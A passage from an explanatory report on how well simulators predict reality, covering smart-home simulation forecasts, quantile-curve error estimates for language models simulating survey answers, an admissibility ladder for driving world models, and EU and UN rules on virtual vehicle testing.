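| Trust the pass (1% risk every time) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| One rate for each chain of devices and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup table for each device and command | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's groups | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Assuming that the simulated pass would hold was the worst forecast in both sets of sessions. SimVerity's forecasts were better than the rates for each chain and delay in all 11 sessions, but worse than the lookup table in seven of the eight sessions in the second set. The researchers ran that whole set on one day and used curtains to control the light. The lookup table, which records how each device behaved last time, works very well when conditions change so little. Zhan and colleagues suggest that their groups may do better when conditions shift, but the first set, under natural light, was too small to settle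 this.

The reported $p$-value of 0.0039 for winning all eight sessions in the second set is the probability of eight heads in eight coin tosses. This calculation treats the sessions as independent, but six of the eight produced identical results in all 12 trials, as might be expected from the same devices on the same day. The eight sessions are therefore weaker evidence than sessions in eight different homes would be.

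### A second simulator and two more buildings

Zhan and colleagues also compared SimuHome's verdicts with those of another simulator, S5-HES, on 160 of the light trials. The verdicts never differed when both simulators could give one. S5-HES runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not give a verdict on the 40 checks made after 0.05 seconds.

Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false clearance rate for observable effect from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120). The second simulator only removed a quarter of the cases, including some of the worst ones, without detecting any failures. The driving simulators that Sorokin and colleagues compared did disagree, so a second simulator is sometimes informative, but a developer can't assume it will be.

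The results also varied between buildings. In 200 trials across an office and a second home, there were no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled state. The software there waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it. The cameras in both buildings were too slow to capture what happened within a fraction of a second, so SimVerity abstained on those checks.

The forecasts cover one chain of devices in one home, and the physical tests used mostly lights and sensors, so the 17.5% figure is not an estimate for smart homes in general. A company with different devices would have to repeat the measurements on those devices, and do so again after a software update that changed when they report their state.

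### Measuring the size of the error

Many simulators produce a number, such as the share of customers who would accept an offer, and a pass-or-fail comparison discards the size of the error. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate how that error varies from one scenario to the next, because a good average can hide a few very bad scenarios. In their main example, language models simulate people's answers to survey questions, and each question is a scenario. The method has three steps:

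1. For each question, use a sample of real people to calculate a range that probably contains the true average answer.
2. Find the largest gap between the simulated average and any value in that range. Suppose answers run from −1 to 1, the range is 0.10 to 0.30, and the simulated average is 0.05. The method uses a gap of 0.25, although the gap from the middle of the range is only 0.15.
3. Sort these cautious gaps from smallest to largest. The resulting *quantile curve* shows how large an error to expect for any chosen share of questions.

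Some of the ranges will miss the true average, so the tester has to read the curve at a slightly higher point. If the ranges contain the true average with average probability $\gamma$, the error limit for a share $\tau$ of questions is at the point $\gamma\tau + (1-\gamma)$. In the survey test, $\gamma$ was about 0.87, so the limit for 90% of questions is at the 91.3% point of the sorted gaps.

This simple version of the guarantee needs a very large number of scenarios. With the test's 235 questions, a strict guarantee requires a further adjustment, and the share it guarantees is still about 10.5 percentage points below the chosen share.

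Each scenario also needs more than one real observation. Suppose a tester gets only one person's answer to each of many yes-or-no questions, and half of the answers are "yes". People might be evenly split on every question, or they might all agree on each one, answering "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest. The data would look the same in both cases, but a simulator that always predicted an even split would be perfect in the first and badly wrong in the second.

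Lin and colleagues tested four language models on questions from the World Values Survey, comparing 200 simulated answers with 450 to 500 human ones for most questions. The size of GPT-4o's errors varied least across questions, with GPT-5 mini close behind. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 had much larger errors on their worst questions. All four models did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions, but had large errors on some of the rest. A simple method that copied human answers to similar questions also did well on most questions, which suggests that real data on related cases can be as useful as an elaborate simulator.

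Because the method is cautious by design, its curve greatly overstated the error with 50 people per question, compared with a curve based on all of the more than 90,000 respondents. The two curves were much closer with 500 or more people per question.

A developer can use the curve to set a safety margin, but it does not give the false clearance risk directly. Suppose a chatbot must satisfy 80% of customers, and the developer accepts only scenarios where the simulated figure is at least 90%. The curve shows that the error exceeds 10 points in 5% of all scenarios. If half of the scenarios are accepted, all of the large errors could be in that half, so up to 10% of the accepted scenarios could be false clearances. To get a tighter limit, the developer has to measure the errors among the accepted scenarios.

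The guarantee also assumes that the tested scenarios are a random sample of the scenarios the simulator will be used for later. It does not cover conditions that change over time, or simulations in which each step depends on earlier ones. A multi-turn conversation with an agent therefore needs a different analysis unless the tester treats the whole conversation as one scenario and compares only its outcome.

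### When the simulator is a learned world model

Both methods compare a simulated outcome with a real one. The comparison is harder when the simulator is a learned world model. Suppose a recording shows a driver going through a junction, and the software under test brakes instead. The world model generates a video of the braking car and the traffic behind it. No recording shows what that traffic would have done, because the driver never braked.

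A world model also has no separate brake or tyre model for an engineer to check. It learns how the world responds to a car's actions from recordings of ordinary driving, so it has few examples of unusual actions. Oefinger and colleagues call this the *action-coverage gap*. Unsafe driving software is especially likely to take such actions, so the world model may be least reliable where testers most need it. Simulators that rebuild a recorded scene are somewhat easier to check, since a developer can at least compare their images with the recording.

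Oefinger and colleagues propose an *admissibility ladder* of five levels. A world model has to meet each level before moving to the next:

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent. |
| L1 | Different driving commands lead to suitably different videos. |
| L2 | The world model's reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and it refuses cases outside them. |
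| L3 | When a test fails at or beyond those limits, the developer can tell whether the simulator or the driving software was at fault. |
| L4 | Within those limits, good results in simulation go with good results in reality. |

They tried the lower levels on two world models, Vista and Epona, using 400 short driving clips for each. A separate program worked out from each generated video which way the car had gone.

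| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Followed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time with that average within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Both models reached L1 because they matched the command more often than the 12.5% expected from random guessing. But L1 is a low standard, as Vista reached it despite failing to follow two out of three commands. The 1.8 m limit is half the width of a traffic lane. In the earlier braking example, the car takes three seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so Vista would usually have drifted past this limit about halfway through an emergency stop.

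These figures show only whether the simulated car followed its commands. The researchers did not check whether other cars reacted realistically or whether either model could refuse unfamiliar cases, so neither model completed L2. L3 and L4 require records of real failures and real driving results, which more computing power can't provide.

Engineers can't check every future that such a world model predicts, but they can stage some of them on a test track, such as the car that brakes at the junction, and measure how often the model was right. Oefinger and colleagues describe the gap between the model and reality as immeasurable, which is too strong, because their own L4 requires someone to measure it.

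L4 also requires only a correlation. A simulator can rank driving systems correctly while passing some that are unsafe, so its users would still need to know the false clearance risk. Zhan and colleagues say their method could supply this kind of evidence for world models, but they have tried it only on conventional simulators.

### What vehicle regulators require

Regulators already have rules for deciding when to accept simulated tests of automated vehicles. The most detailed are in EU Regulation 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They use the same definition of validation as simulation engineers. A manufacturer that wants to use virtual tests has to write a "simulation handbook" covering:

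- what the simulation is for, its assumptions and known limits, and why the remaining difference from reality is acceptable for the test
- the data used to tune and validate it
- checks for coding errors and rounding errors, and an analysis of which settings affect the results most
- comparisons with real measurements, such as speeds, positions or the moment when the car brakes
- the uncertainty in the results, and safety margins to allow for it
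- the competence of the people who validate and use the simulation.

The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulation that produced certification data and be able to repeat any run that involves chance. An outside assessor can therefore trace a result to the software that produced it, which is often impossible with published tests of language models.

But the regulation sets no numerical limit on the error and requires no estimate of false clearance risk. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold for agreement and must justify them. For some simulation tools, the assessor may decide whether a full assessment is necessary. The approval authority must review the documents and "may", but need not, carry out physical tests of the simulation.

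A simulator can closely match a real car's speeds and positions and still produce a different test result. If it predicts stopping distance to within half a metre, and the simulated car stops 30 cm short of a pedestrian, the real car might hit the pedestrian. Safety margins are meant to prevent this, for example by requiring the simulated car to stop at least half a metre away. They work only if the manufacturer has correctly estimated the simulator's error for that situation.

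The regulation says that the validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulation to perform the same way in scenarios outside the validated range. This requirement is probably impossible to meet in full because, as the braking simulator showed, agreement at one speed can't establish agreement at another. A manufacturer can offer good reasons to expect agreement outside the validated range, and an assessor then has to judge whether those reasons are good enough.

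*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking in March 2026 but left the requirements for simulations unchanged. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for valet parking.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum on vehicle regulations adopted similar rules for use worldwide, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One part, Regulation 185, has not yet taken effect. According to the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months.

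These rules centre on a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. Virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). However, session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) say the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

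This flexibility is useful because a single error limit could hardly suit both a parking system and a motorway taxi. It also leaves much to the judgment of assessors, who were still discussing how to interpret the rules at a workshop in October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Experts who want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle regulations have yet to agree on how to treat uncertainty, safety margins and levels of credibility (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026).

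The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report serious crashes without delay and to show every year that their vehicles' safety record is consistent with the assessment before release. These reports could reveal that a vehicle was wrongly cleared, but only after it was on public roads.

Euro NCAP (2025), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, comes closer to measuring false clearances directly. A manufacturer can submit simulated predictions of how well a car avoids crashes. Euro NCAP then runs a random selection of the test cases with a real car, so the manufacturer can't steer the check towards cases where its simulation works well. The number of cases still limits the conclusion. If Euro NCAP checked ten simulated passes from a large set and the real car passed them all, the false clearance risk could still be as high as 26%.
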